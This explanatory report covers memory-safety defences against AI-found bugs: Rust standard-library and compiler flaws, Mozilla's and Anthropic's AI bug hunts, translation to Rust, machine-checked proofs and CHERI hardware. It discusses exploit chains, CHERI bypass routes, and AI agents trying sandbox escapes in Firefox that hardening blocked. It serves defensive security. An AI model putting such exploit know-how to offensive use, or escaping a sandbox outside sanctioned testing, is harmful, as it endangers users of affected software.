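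Firefox has included Rust since 2016, and its engine for applying page styles has been in Rust since 2017. Firefox's JavaScript engine is still mostly C++ and has much the same problem as V8. Microsoft began adding Rust to the Windows kernel in 2023, starting with part of its graphics code, but the kernel remains mostly C and C++. An attacker looking for a memory-safety bug in any of these products still has plenty of old code to search.

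### Microsoft's findings in Rust's standard library

Almost every Rust program depends on the standard library, which provides basic features such as lists, text handling and file access. Much of it uses unsafe code behind safe functions. On 9 November 2026, FORGE Lab reported that it had found several memory-safety bugs in the library using Hyenas, a research version of MDASH. Some of the bugs let entirely safe code cause undefined behaviour. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces the bugs to three kinds of misplaced trust.

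Some unsafe code was correct only if the code it called didn't panic. For example, a library function might move an item out of a list, call a function the programmer supplied, and then update the list. If the supplied function panics, the program starts cleaning up while the list still includes the moved item, and may free the same memory twice.

Other unsafe code relied on the programmer's own functions being correct. For example, the library might reserve memory for the number of items a collection reports. If the collection reports 10 items but supplies 12, the last two could be written outside the reserved memory, even if the programmer wrote no unsafe code.

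The remaining pattern was reliance on the operating system. The library calls it for tasks such as reading files, and unsafe code can go wrong if the result breaks the library's assumptions, for instance if the returned length exceeds the buffer size.

These examples illustrate the patterns rather than particular bugs that FORGE found. In all three, an attacker needs a program that uses the faulty function and a way to trigger the panic, the incorrect answer or the strange reply from the system, so they can't take over just any Rust program by sending it bad data. The bugs still matter because so many programs share the library, but most of those programs will never meet these conditions.

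Bae has been looking for such bugs for years. As a researcher at Georgia Tech, he helped build Rudra, which scanned 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, two of them in the standard library, according to the university. Rudra looked for known bug patterns, including code that goes wrong after a panic. FORGE has now found more bugs of this kind in some of the most carefully reviewed Rust code. Bae says bugs at the boundary with the operating system can now be found too.

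He still considers Rust's high standard "worth keeping", although it is hard to meet. The findings support that view. A C function that corrupts memory when the caller breaks an unwritten rule may be working as intended, but in Rust the same behavior is a bug that the library's developers have to fix. Every program rebuilt with the fixed version then benefits.

The Rust Foundation and Amazon run a contest to help the standard library's developers prove mathematically that its roughly 34,000 functions can't cause undefined behaviour. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that an automatic tool had created 16,748 tests for this purpose by September 2026, and 11,970 had passed. Only about a third of the tests covered unsafe functions or safe functions containing unsafe code, where the danger lies. The tests also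 look for particular errors, such as access outside an object's bounds, so passing one doesn't rule out every mistake.

### Errors in the compiler itself

Rust's guarantee also depends on the borrow checker working correctly. In August 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a bug that Claude had found in it. The compiler accepted a short program that contained no unsafe code but read memory after freeing it. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bug had existed since April 2019 and was still open on 3 December. Claude found several dozen such problems in total, some of which Rust's developers had already fixed. About 178 similar issues remain open.

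In October, someone reported an even older bug, in which the compiler sometimes fails to enforce a rule that an object may hold only data that lasts for the whole run of the program. Owen reports that, according to the Rust project, the bug is 11 years old and only deliberately malicious code could exploit it. An attacker who can add such code to a program, perhaps through a malicious package, usually has much simpler ways to do harm.

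These errors are most serious for services that compile and run strangers' Rust code and rely on the compiler to keep it from doing damage. For a phone or browser, the risk is that a programmer accidentally makes one of these mistakes and the compiler misses it. That probably happens very rarely, since the two errors went unnoticed for 7 and 11 years. Anthropic describes its findings as bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

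### Bugs that Rust does not prevent

A memory-safe Rust program can still have security flaws. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has been replacing its basic command-line tools with Rust versions, but its April 2026 release kept the old programs for copying, moving and deleting files. The Rust consultancy corrode explains that an audit had found many cases where a tool checked a file's location and then used it in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker could substitute a link to a different file. Rust's borrow checker can't catch this because the change happens on the disk rather than in the program's memory.

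AI models are getting better at finding such logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested models on 21 old bugs, eight of them in a PNG decoder written in Rust. The models got the source code but no description of the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Many of these bugs only produce wrong output, so the test measures skill at finding mistakes rather than at finding ways to attack.

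Some logic bugs lead to memory corruption. Linux lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel through a system called eBPF, after a verifier has checked that the code is safe. Faisal reports that Claude found more than 100 errors in the verifier's logic. If the verifier accepts unsafe code, that code may be able to corrupt the kernel's memory. Translating the verifier into Rust would not fix these logic errors, just as a Rust version of Maglev could still produce faulty machine code.

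## AI used by defenders: bug fixing, translation to Rust and machine-checked proofs

Rust protects old C and C++ code only if someone rewrites it. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix bugs in that code, or to prove that it has no bugs of a particular kind. All three reduce the cost model's *n*, the number of bugs available to an attacker.

### Firefox's security fixes

Mozilla fixed 258 Firefox security bugs in all of 2025 and 423 in April 2026 alone, according to monthly figures from a Mozilla chart that the programmer Willison describes.

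The increase started in February. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, 22 of them about security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Some of the other 90 were of a kind already found by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unexpected inputs and watching for crashes. But Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that the model also found types of logic error that fuzzing had missed. Mozilla then built its own search system and used it with Mythos Preview to find another 271 bugs, which it fixed in Firefox 150.

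*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) describes how Mozilla gives each AI agent one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. Running the test filters out the false reports that had made earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 impractical. Engineers then decide how serious each bug is, write a fix and ship it.

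Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. SecurityWeek inferred at first that many of them were minor, because Claude was credited with only three CVEs in the official list for Firefox 150. That count was misleading because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself, and a single CVE in that release covered 154 of them.

A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and doesn't usually check whether anyone could build an exploit. Many of the 180 may therefore be useless to an attacker, and most of the rest would be only one link in an exploit chain.

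Outsiders reported 41 of the 423 bugs Mozilla fixed in April. Those 41 alone are more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in any month of 2025. Mozilla found the other 382 itself, using AI to find 271 of them and about two-thirds of the remaining 111. Its AI searches therefore account for roughly 345 of the month's fixes, or about 80%.

Mozilla took about two months to get from Anthropic's first reports to Firefox 150. More than 100 people contributed code, so Mozilla's speed depended on a large team as well as a good model.

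Older hardening stopped some of the AI agents' attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox. Researchers had earlier escaped it by tampering with prototypes, shared JavaScript objects that other objects inherit from, in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla responded by freezing these prototypes by default instead of fixing each case separately. Mozilla saw in its logs that the agents had tried this route many times and that the change had blocked them.

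### Is Firefox running out of bugs?

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that the bugs are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also told SecurityWeek that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If AI can find everything experts can, attackers lose an important advantage. An attacker can spend months of an expert's time looking for one bug, but no vendor can do that for every file.

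The numbers don't yet show that Firefox's stock of hidden bugs is shrinking. Claude found 22 security bugs for Firefox 148 and 271 for Firefox 150, but the second search used a stronger model and a better system. To measure a decline, Mozilla would have to search the same code again with the same model and effort. In May, Mozilla said it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs and was still searching selected areas. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (July 2026) mentions hundreds of bugs but gives no newer count.

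Defenders could estimate how many bugs remain with the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, which is to mark one catch and count the marked fish in the next. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* bugs, with *m* in common, the total is roughly *ab*/*m*. Suppose one model finds 200 bugs and another finds 150. If they have 100 in common, there are about 300 bugs in all and 50 left to find. If they have only 10 in common, there are about 3,000 in all and 2,660 left to find. Models probably tend to find the same easy bugs, which would make this estimate too low. Mozilla already checks for duplicates, so it should have most of the data it needs to make the estimate.

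Holley's argument also requires that developers don't add bugs faster than they remove them. Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers submit it, which should help. But the method works best on bugs that cause a crash, and Anthropic points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. AI searches may therefore clear memory-safety bugs sooner than logic bugs.

### Project Glasswing's backlog

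In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure important software. The organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity bugs in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The update gives no total of bugs fixed, though it mentions a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches.

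Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and for these it does publish the number of fixes. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source bugs, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
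| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 bugs a day and developers fixed about three.

Not all of the backlog is recent. Even if all 629 fixes were for bugs that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, at least 61% of those early reports still had no known fix more than five months later. Software companies usually allow 90 days before publishing a bug. In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs took two weeks to fix on average, but that average can include only fixed bugs.

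The real backlog is probably smaller than the table shows. Anthropic may miss fixes that developers make without announcing them. It also sent 3,225 of the reports to developers without an independent check, so some may be wrong. Outside security firms checked 6,376 other candidates and confirmed 94% as real bugs, although their definition of a real bug includes those that developers don't intend to fix.

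Some outsiders are sceptical. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the bugs had a fix and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes, short fingerprints that will let others check the bug details once Anthropic reveals them. VulnCheck, a security company, examined the ledger after five months and reported many discrepancies, including misleading dates, but still considers AI tools very useful for finding bugs.

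About two-thirds of the roughly 95 CVEs that Anthropic lists publicly are out-of-bounds or use-after-free bugs. They affect widely used programs such as OpenSSL, nginx and the Linux kernel. Glasswing is therefore removing many bugs of the kind that memory tagging and Rust are meant to deal with. It is also removing bugs that neither would stop, such as those that allow forged certificates.

Open-source projects have too few people to write fixes. Many of their developers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool with the older Opus 4.7 fixed over 2,100 bugs in their own code in three weeks, or about 100 a day across all customers, compared with three a day for the open-source projects. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to fix their own code directly.

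### Translating C and C++ to Rust

Translating a program to Rust could remove thousands of memory-safety bugs without anyone finding them first. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) to automate this, aiming for code that resembles the work of a skilled Rust programmer. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, described a goal to eliminate all the company's C and C++ by 2030 with the help of AI. He later clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) links to news that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is also developing a C-to-Rust translator.

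A literal translation into Rust is fairly easy but does little for security. In the chat program, the C function that copies a name might receive only the buffer's address. A translator can turn that address into a raw pointer inside an unsafe block, and the 24-byte name will still overflow the buffer. To produce safe Rust, the translator has to work out from the rest of the program how long the buffer is, who owns it and when it should be freed. In a large program, the answers may depend on code in distant files or on unwritten rules.

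Researchers at Inria and Microsoft have translated a cryptographic library into 80,000 lines of safe Rust. The library was unusually well suited to translation because its developers had written it in a restricted style and proved it correct. Browsers and kernels contain far more code whose parts share and change the same objects in complicated ways. For these programs, there is much less evidence for translation than for AI bug-finding.

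Partial translation also leaves a boundary where Rust and C code depend on each other's correctness. Anthropic's public list of bugs includes a use-after-free in a Rust file from Suricata, a network-monitoring program written in both languages. Safe Rust should have prevented it, so unsafe code or the boundary with C was probably involved.

Developers also need to check that the translated program still does its job. They can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but the two should not always match. A good translation behaves like the original for a 10-byte name and differently for a 24-byte one, so someone has to decide which differences are improvements.

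Anthropic did a large comparison of this kind when Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language. OpenNET reports that the new program and the standard interpreter, which is written in C, gave the same result for 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random Python programs, and that the rest, roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases. Even if every result had matched, the test would have shown with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2 in a million random programs behave differently, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Claude therefore also produced a proof that the interpreter follows Python's rules.

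### Proofs for 123 libraries

A formal proof can rule out a type of bug, including cases nobody has thought to test. Researchers write a mathematical model of how the program runs and a property it should have. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

Machine-checked proofs used to be extremely slow to write. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to verify 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

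Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work that Anthropic and a company called Theorem presented in October 2026. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which uses small test programs that pass an input to a library. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

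Fuzzing cannot show that a program is safe for every possible input, because even a 20-byte file has 2¹⁶⁰ possible contents, or about 10⁴⁸. A proof covers them all by showing that each step of the program keeps a safety condition true. Suppose a corrected chat program copies a name one byte at a time and stops when its 16-byte buffer is full. The condition is that it has copied at most 16 bytes. This is true at the start, when it has copied none, and it stays true after each step because the program checks for a full buffer before copying another byte. Names of any length therefore cannot overflow the buffer. Without the check, the proof fails at the seventeenth byte, which shows where the bug is.

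OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The machine-checked proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody could review that by hand, but people need to check only the model, the property being proved and the proof checker.

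The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires and keeps programs separate from one another, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. In August, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents a program from learning information without permission. The two projects therefore can't be compared by dividing person-years by lines of code. Claude did attempt a proof closer to seL4's standard, which was that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published specification.

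Unlike a bug search, a proof guarantees that if its assumptions hold, no attacker can find a bug of the kind it rules out, however capable their AI becomes.

### The gap between the proofs and real devices

Those assumptions are a serious limitation for now. Claude's proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few phones or servers use, with a simple C library called musl. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that most people run the same libraries on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, a more complicated C library. A routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, while the glibc version selected for Leip's x86 processor takes 316.

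Leip's team started work in mid-September and by 30 October had a proof covering a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc. The proof applies to one processor and assumes, among other things, that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The result suggests the move to common hardware is possible, but the team has not yet shown that it can repeat this for hundreds of libraries.

The October proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs or malfunctioning processors. They cover a library only as its test programs use it, so a browser that calls a function in some other way gets no guarantee. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing the right properties and assumptions becomes the hard part.

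The software that a verified program runs on can still have bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the researcher kirancodes describes fuzzing a version of zlib verified in the language Lean and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

Program size is another obstacle. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, which rules out the Linux kernel. Small libraries that decode images, audio and documents look like better targets. Proving a decoder safe would remove the first step of many zero-click attacks, even if the kernel still had bugs.

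### Why fixing is harder than finding

An attacker can use a bug as soon as an exploit works, but a defender has to write a fix, test it, release it and get people to install it. Each published fix also helps attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed, even though Mozilla keeps its bug reports private until most users have updated. A month with 423 fixes gives attackers many more bugs to try to exploit on devices that haven't updated.

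Defenders also have to guard against every route, because attackers need only one that works. Exploit chains reduce this disadvantage, because a route needs a suitable bug at every stage. Suppose, as in the earlier cost model, that a chain needs three independent links, each with 100 candidate bugs, and that 1 in 50 of those bugs survives the defences.

| Bugs that defenders remove | Total removed | Attacker's chance of a full chain |
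|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65% |
| Half of those for every link | 150 | 26% |
| 90% of those for one link | 90 | 14% |
| 90% of those for every link | 270 | 0.6% |

Removing 90 bugs from one link helps more than removing 150 spread evenly across all three. This favours concentrating on one layer, such as the sandbox, if attackers can't bypass it. XBOW's Chrome chain bypassed two processes by using a bug in Crashpad, so defenders first have to find out which layers attackers can't bypass.

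Defenders have the advantage of access to the source code of proprietary programs. They also benefit because a fix permanently protects every updated device, while an exploit loses value as people update. Anthropic expects software to become much safer in the long run because developers will catch bugs before release, but it warns of a dangerous period in which AI finds bugs faster than people fix them.

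Early access to the best models is meant to get defenders through that period. In October, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. At the rate open-source developers have fixed bugs since May, they would need almost four years to fix those Anthropic has already reported, even if it reported no more. Uncounted fixes and false reports may make that estimate too high, but the head start would be long enough only if the estimate were at least six times too high.

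## CHERI: hardware that checks every pointer

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, blocks most memory-safety bugs. Developers could recompile their old C and C++ programs for it instead of finding and fixing the bugs one at a time. CHERI always stops overflows, whereas memory tagging sometimes relies on chance. But as of December 2026, no phone, PC or server maker appears to have committed to using it.

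### What a capability contains

On an ordinary 64-bit processor, a pointer is only a number, so an attacker who can write the right number into memory has made a working pointer. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which have 128 bits plus a hidden validity bit. Half of the 128 bits hold the address. The rest hold the bounds of the memory the capability can reach and its permissions, such as whether a program may write to that memory or run code stored there.

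*Architectural rules for capability use*, in CTSRD-CHERI's project documentation, describes two rules that protect capabilities. Software can create a valid capability only from another valid one, and the new capability can't have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. When a computer starts, its first software receives capabilities for all memory. Each layer of software then passes on narrower ones, until an allocator returns a capability for a single object. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) explains that nothing in the system can turn that capability into a pointer to a different object.

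If a program writes ordinary data over any part of a capability, the processor clears the validity bit, and any later attempt to use the capability stops the program. An attacker therefore cannot redirect a pointer by overwriting it this way.

CHERI stores one validity bit for every 16 bytes of memory, an overhead of about 0.8%, compared with 3% for MTE's tags. Its longer pointers add more overhead, because they take up twice as much space as ordinary pointers in memory and in the processor's caches.

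### The overflow in the chat program

Suppose the chat program's 16-byte buffer starts at address 1,000. The allocator returns a capability that covers addresses 1,000 to 1,015. When the program copies in a 24-byte name, the first 16 bytes fit. The seventeenth would go to address 1,016, which is outside the bounds, so the processor stops the program before it overwrites the neighbouring object.

MTE would usually stop this overflow too, but it can miss a write that lands farther away if the tags happen to match. CHERI compares the address with the bounds, so every write outside the buffer fails, however often the attacker tries.

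If the name and the function's address are fields of the same object, the bounds normally cover both, and the processor allows the overflow. But overwriting the address clears its validity bit, so the program stops when it tries to call the function. An overflow into ordinary data, such as a user's permissions, would still work. A compiler option can narrow the bounds to a single field (Joly and Amar, 2021, *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*).

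Programs that manage their own memory are a problem for CHERI, as they are for MTE. The Dolby decoder, for example, would get one capability for its whole block of memory unless its developers added code to narrow the bounds for each part.

CHERI also doesn't depend on secrets. Joly and Amar point out that defeating ASLR gains an attacker nothing, because knowing an address is not enough to make a pointer to it. This would hold no matter how good AI models became at finding leaked addresses.

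The way CHERI checks pointers makes it a hard barrier for bugs that can only reach outside an object's bounds, so *q* is zero for those bugs in the cost model.

### Freed memory and revocation

Bounds don't stop a use-after-free. When the browser in the earlier example frees a tab object, the old pointer's address and bounds are still valid and its validity bit is still set, so the processor lets the browser use it.

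CHERI systems deal with this through revocation. The allocator quarantines freed memory instead of reusing it immediately. From time to time, the system searches the program's memory for capabilities that point into the quarantine and clears their validity bits. It can find them all because the validity bit distinguishes a pointer from a number that looks like one. The allocator reuses the memory only after the search is complete. Until then, the browser's old pointer still works, but it reaches only the old tab's leftover data.

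The amount of searching depends on how much freed memory the system holds in quarantine. Suppose a program has 1,000 megabytes in use and the system searches whenever the quarantine reaches 250 megabytes. Each search covers up to 1,250 megabytes, or 5 bytes for every byte freed. If the quarantine can grow to 1,000 megabytes, the search falls to 2 bytes per byte freed, but the program needs twice as much memory as it has in use. Real systems can search less by skipping pages that contain no capabilities.

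Early versions froze the whole program during a search. Newer versions let it keep running, checking each capability as the program loads it (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*). These versions still need a short freeze to inspect the processor's registers.

Revocation works for ordinary programs on CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI, but the CheriBSD kernel doesn't have it. Kernels allocate and free memory extremely often, as Linux does for every network packet, and Li and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether revocation is practical there. Revocation also doesn't cover the stack or a program's global data.

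### Compartments inside a program

Code can reach only the memory for which it holds capabilities, so developers can use capabilities to divide a program into compartments. For example, they might give an image decoder one capability for the file it reads and another for the picture it produces. An attacker who took over the decoder could not then read the rest of the app's memory.

Compartments call one another through sealed capabilities, which a program can't alter or use to read memory. Each call starts at an entry point that the developers chose, so a compromised compartment can't jump into the middle of another's code.

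Chrome separates its components by running them in different processes, but communication between processes is slow, which limits how many processes a program can use. Grisenthwaite (2022), of Arm, says that CHERI compartments can be orders of magnitude faster than processes and that they lengthen exploit chains. If every media decoder had its own compartment, an attacker who took over a decoder would need another flaw to reach the rest of the app.

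Compartments can also limit the damage from a crash. Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021), in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, suggested that a malicious picture could produce a "broken image" icon instead of crashing the whole program. They only sketched such designs on a whiteboard, and they said developers needed much better tools to build them.

### How many past bugs CHERI would have stopped

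Microsoft's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed all the memory-safety bugs reported to the company in 2019 and found that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have stopped at least two-thirds of them. Li and colleagues examined 439 kernel flaws, including many unrelated to memory safety. Both studies found that much of CHERI's benefit depends on revocation.

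| Flaws examined | Stopped without revocation | Stopped with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, reported in 2019 | about 43% | almost 70% |
| Linux and FreeBSD kernels, 439 flaws | 35% | 61% |
| Linux drivers only, 234 flaws | 38% | 70% |

The Microsoft percentages in the table come from the company's 2022 article, which describes them as shares of all reported vulnerabilities. They are probably shares of memory-safety bugs, since the 2020 analysis counted only those.

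The kernel percentages include 60 flaws involving invalid pointers, mostly null pointers, which a program uses when it has no object to point to. Using a null pointer usually crashes an ordinary kernel and would crash a CHERI kernel too, so CHERI often makes little difference to these flaws. A better measure for exploit chains is the 252 flaws that involved out-of-bounds access, use-after-free, freeing memory twice or uninitialised memory. By the researchers' classification, CHERI would stop 207 of these (82%) with revocation but only 94 (37%) without it. A CHERI kernel built today would therefore not stop most of them, though it would often make them harder to exploit.

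Li and colleagues estimate that Rust would have stopped 84% of the driver flaws and CHERI 70%. Rust does better on uninitialised memory, for example. But CHERI can protect existing C code without a rewrite, and it can limit the damage from a mistake in Rust's unsafe blocks, so the two would work well together.

### Changing old software to use CHERI

Watson and colleagues recompiled about 6 million lines of C and C++ from a Linux-style desktop, including its window system and applications. They had to change roughly 1,600 lines (0.026%). The work took the equivalent of about one full-time person for three months.

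They also reviewed past security advisories and judged how many problems CHERI would probably have prevented.

| Software | Share probably prevented |
|---|---|
| X11, the window system | 91% |
| Qt, a toolkit for building applications | 82% |
| KDE, the desktop and its applications | 43% |
| Supporting libraries, mostly for images | 100% |

These estimates are less reliable than the line count. The 91% is 10 of 11 advisories, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 59%. Memory safety would have prevented only 36% of the Qt problems, and the rest depended on compartments that nobody had built. The Qt total also includes a bug in V8, although the team hadn't adapted a browser's JavaScript engine to CHERI. KDE had the worst result because many of its flaws were logic errors, such as an archive tool that could overwrite the wrong file.

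People who helped design CHERI wrote the previous study, so an outside check is useful. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues tried to move six database systems to CHERI in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026). The changes were again small: Redis needed 140 new lines in a program of 281,000, and SQLite needed 35 in 404,000. But they could not move MySQL, because it relies on the cryptographic library OpenSSL, which had no suitable CHERI version, and they did not get DuckDB working either. All six systems worked with MTE.

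The kernel took more work to adapt. Li and colleagues count about 17,000 changed lines in CheriBSD's project to protect its own kernel, most of them made over seven months. Individual drivers often needed only a couple of changed lines. A company adapting another kernel could copy much of this design but would still have to maintain and test the result.

### Speed on the Morello prototype

Arm built a research processor called Morello to test CHERI on a full-sized computer, and its boards became available in early 2022. In *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, Watson, Clarke and colleagues tried to separate CHERI's unavoidable performance overhead from the effects of flaws in the prototype. They used a standard set of programs, and CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results* gives the averages.

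| Version tested | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Original design | 28.0% |
| With a compilation mode that avoids a problem predicting jumps | 15.0% |
| Also with a hardware fix for an exception problem | 7.4% |
| Also with more room for pending writes | 5.7% |

The last two rows come from modified designs that the researchers ran on reprogrammable chips, so nobody can buy a processor with that performance. The researchers attribute most of the unavoidable overhead to longer pointers.

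Meignan--Masson and colleagues found that the slowdown varies widely. On a Morello board, Redis slowed by 5% and LevelDB, another database, by 53%. MTE slowed the same programs by 1% and 7% on an Ampere server. In the worst case, a simple queue shared by two threads took more than nine times as long on Morello, because it repeatedly updated pointers that both threads were using.

The 28% average is within the range Noh and colleagues measured for MTE's strictest mode on the Pixel 8's faster cores, though with different programs. Google leaves MTE off by default on those phones, so a CHERI chip would probably have to perform much closer to the modified designs to be acceptable. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, say CHERI's effect on speed "remains understudied" because designers lacked a detailed simulator. They have released one that can run CheriBSD.

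### Attacks on CHERI systems

Joly and Amar, of Microsoft's security team, attacked an early version of CheriBSD running in an emulator. They targeted JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine in Apple's Safari browser.

Their first attack used a real bug that left a value uninitialised. The bug let them read past the end of an object because the engine's allocator set pointer bounds to 16 kilobytes instead of the object's size. A Cambridge researcher fixed this in a development version. CHERI's guarantee therefore depends on allocators setting the right bounds.

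For the second attack, they could not find a suitable bug in the limited test version, so they added a use-after-free on the stack that let them read and write much of the stack's contents. To run a command of their choice, they found valid pointers in memory and used them in ways the program's developers never intended, rather than forging new ones.

A planted bug this powerful is weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed, but it does show that CHERI can't always prevent an attacker from taking over a program. Revocation still doesn't cover the stack.

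There appears to be no published test of an AI model attacking a CHERI system. The closest is an experiment with a stack overflow that AI had found in FreeBSD, apparently the same one that Mythos Preview exploited over the network. Davis's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* describes how a Cambridge researcher tried the first step of the attack on CheriBSD. The processor detected the overflow before it changed any memory. The kernel then crashed, so an attacker could still have used this overflow to take the server offline, but not to take control of it.

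This was a favourable case for CHERI, since stopping an overflow is what it does best. A fair test would give a strong model a CHERI system and let it look for the bugs most likely to survive. Several kinds would remain:

- **Excessive bounds.** CheriBSD's kernel has 401 places where drivers and other code convert a physical address to a pointer. By 2025 its developers had limited 107 of the resulting pointers to one page of memory, while the other 294 could reach all physical memory. AI models are well suited to searching so many places for a mistake.
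- **Freed memory without revocation.** This includes the stack everywhere and, for now, the whole kernel.
- **Uninitialised memory.** A program can still reveal secrets or, in some cases, reuse a valid pointer left there by earlier code.
- **Type confusion.** If a program treats a number as a pointer, the missing validity bit stops it. If it mistakes one valid pointer for another, the processor can't tell.

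Calif's Mac exploit combined uninitialised memory with type confusion. CHERI would block the simplest way of combining them, in which the attacker learns an address leaked from uninitialised memory and supplies it as a number where the program expects a pointer. Attackers would instead have to find a useful pointer already in memory and get the program to misuse it. That should make fewer pairs of bugs useful, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

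Browser engines are particularly hard to protect with CHERI. If V8 kept storing pointers as 32-bit offsets within its 4-gigabyte region, one capability would probably have to cover the whole region, and the hardware could not enforce boundaries between the objects inside it. Replacing the offsets with capabilities would allow the hardware to enforce those boundaries, but each capability would be four times as long as the offset it replaced. Even then, CHERI would not stop logic flaws.

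### Which CHERI chips exist in late 2026

The first CHERI products are microcontrollers, the small processors inside equipment such as sensors and industrial controllers. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that began at Microsoft, uses the open RISC-V instruction set and includes compartments and reliable protection against the use of freed memory. CHERIoT (2025) announced a stable 1.0 specification. In March, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first chip, made by SCI Semiconductor. The chip runs at up to 250 megahertz, far too slow for a modern phone.

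SCI had planned to begin mass production in 2026. In September it raised £5 million to increase production, according to *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026). But in November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the chips.

In 2023, the processor design company Codasip announced what it called the first commercial RISC-V design with CHERI. RISC-V's members have also been drafting a common standard for CHERI. A common standard matters because developers must compile programs for a particular instruction set, and few will support several incompatible versions.

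The larger obstacle is that CHERI has no commercial version for phones, PCs or servers. Arm has not announced a commercial successor to Morello, and Moore put a question mark after "Commercial CHERI-ARM" in the presentation *About CHERI* (2025). Meignan--Masson and colleagues still used Morello boards for their October 2026 paper.

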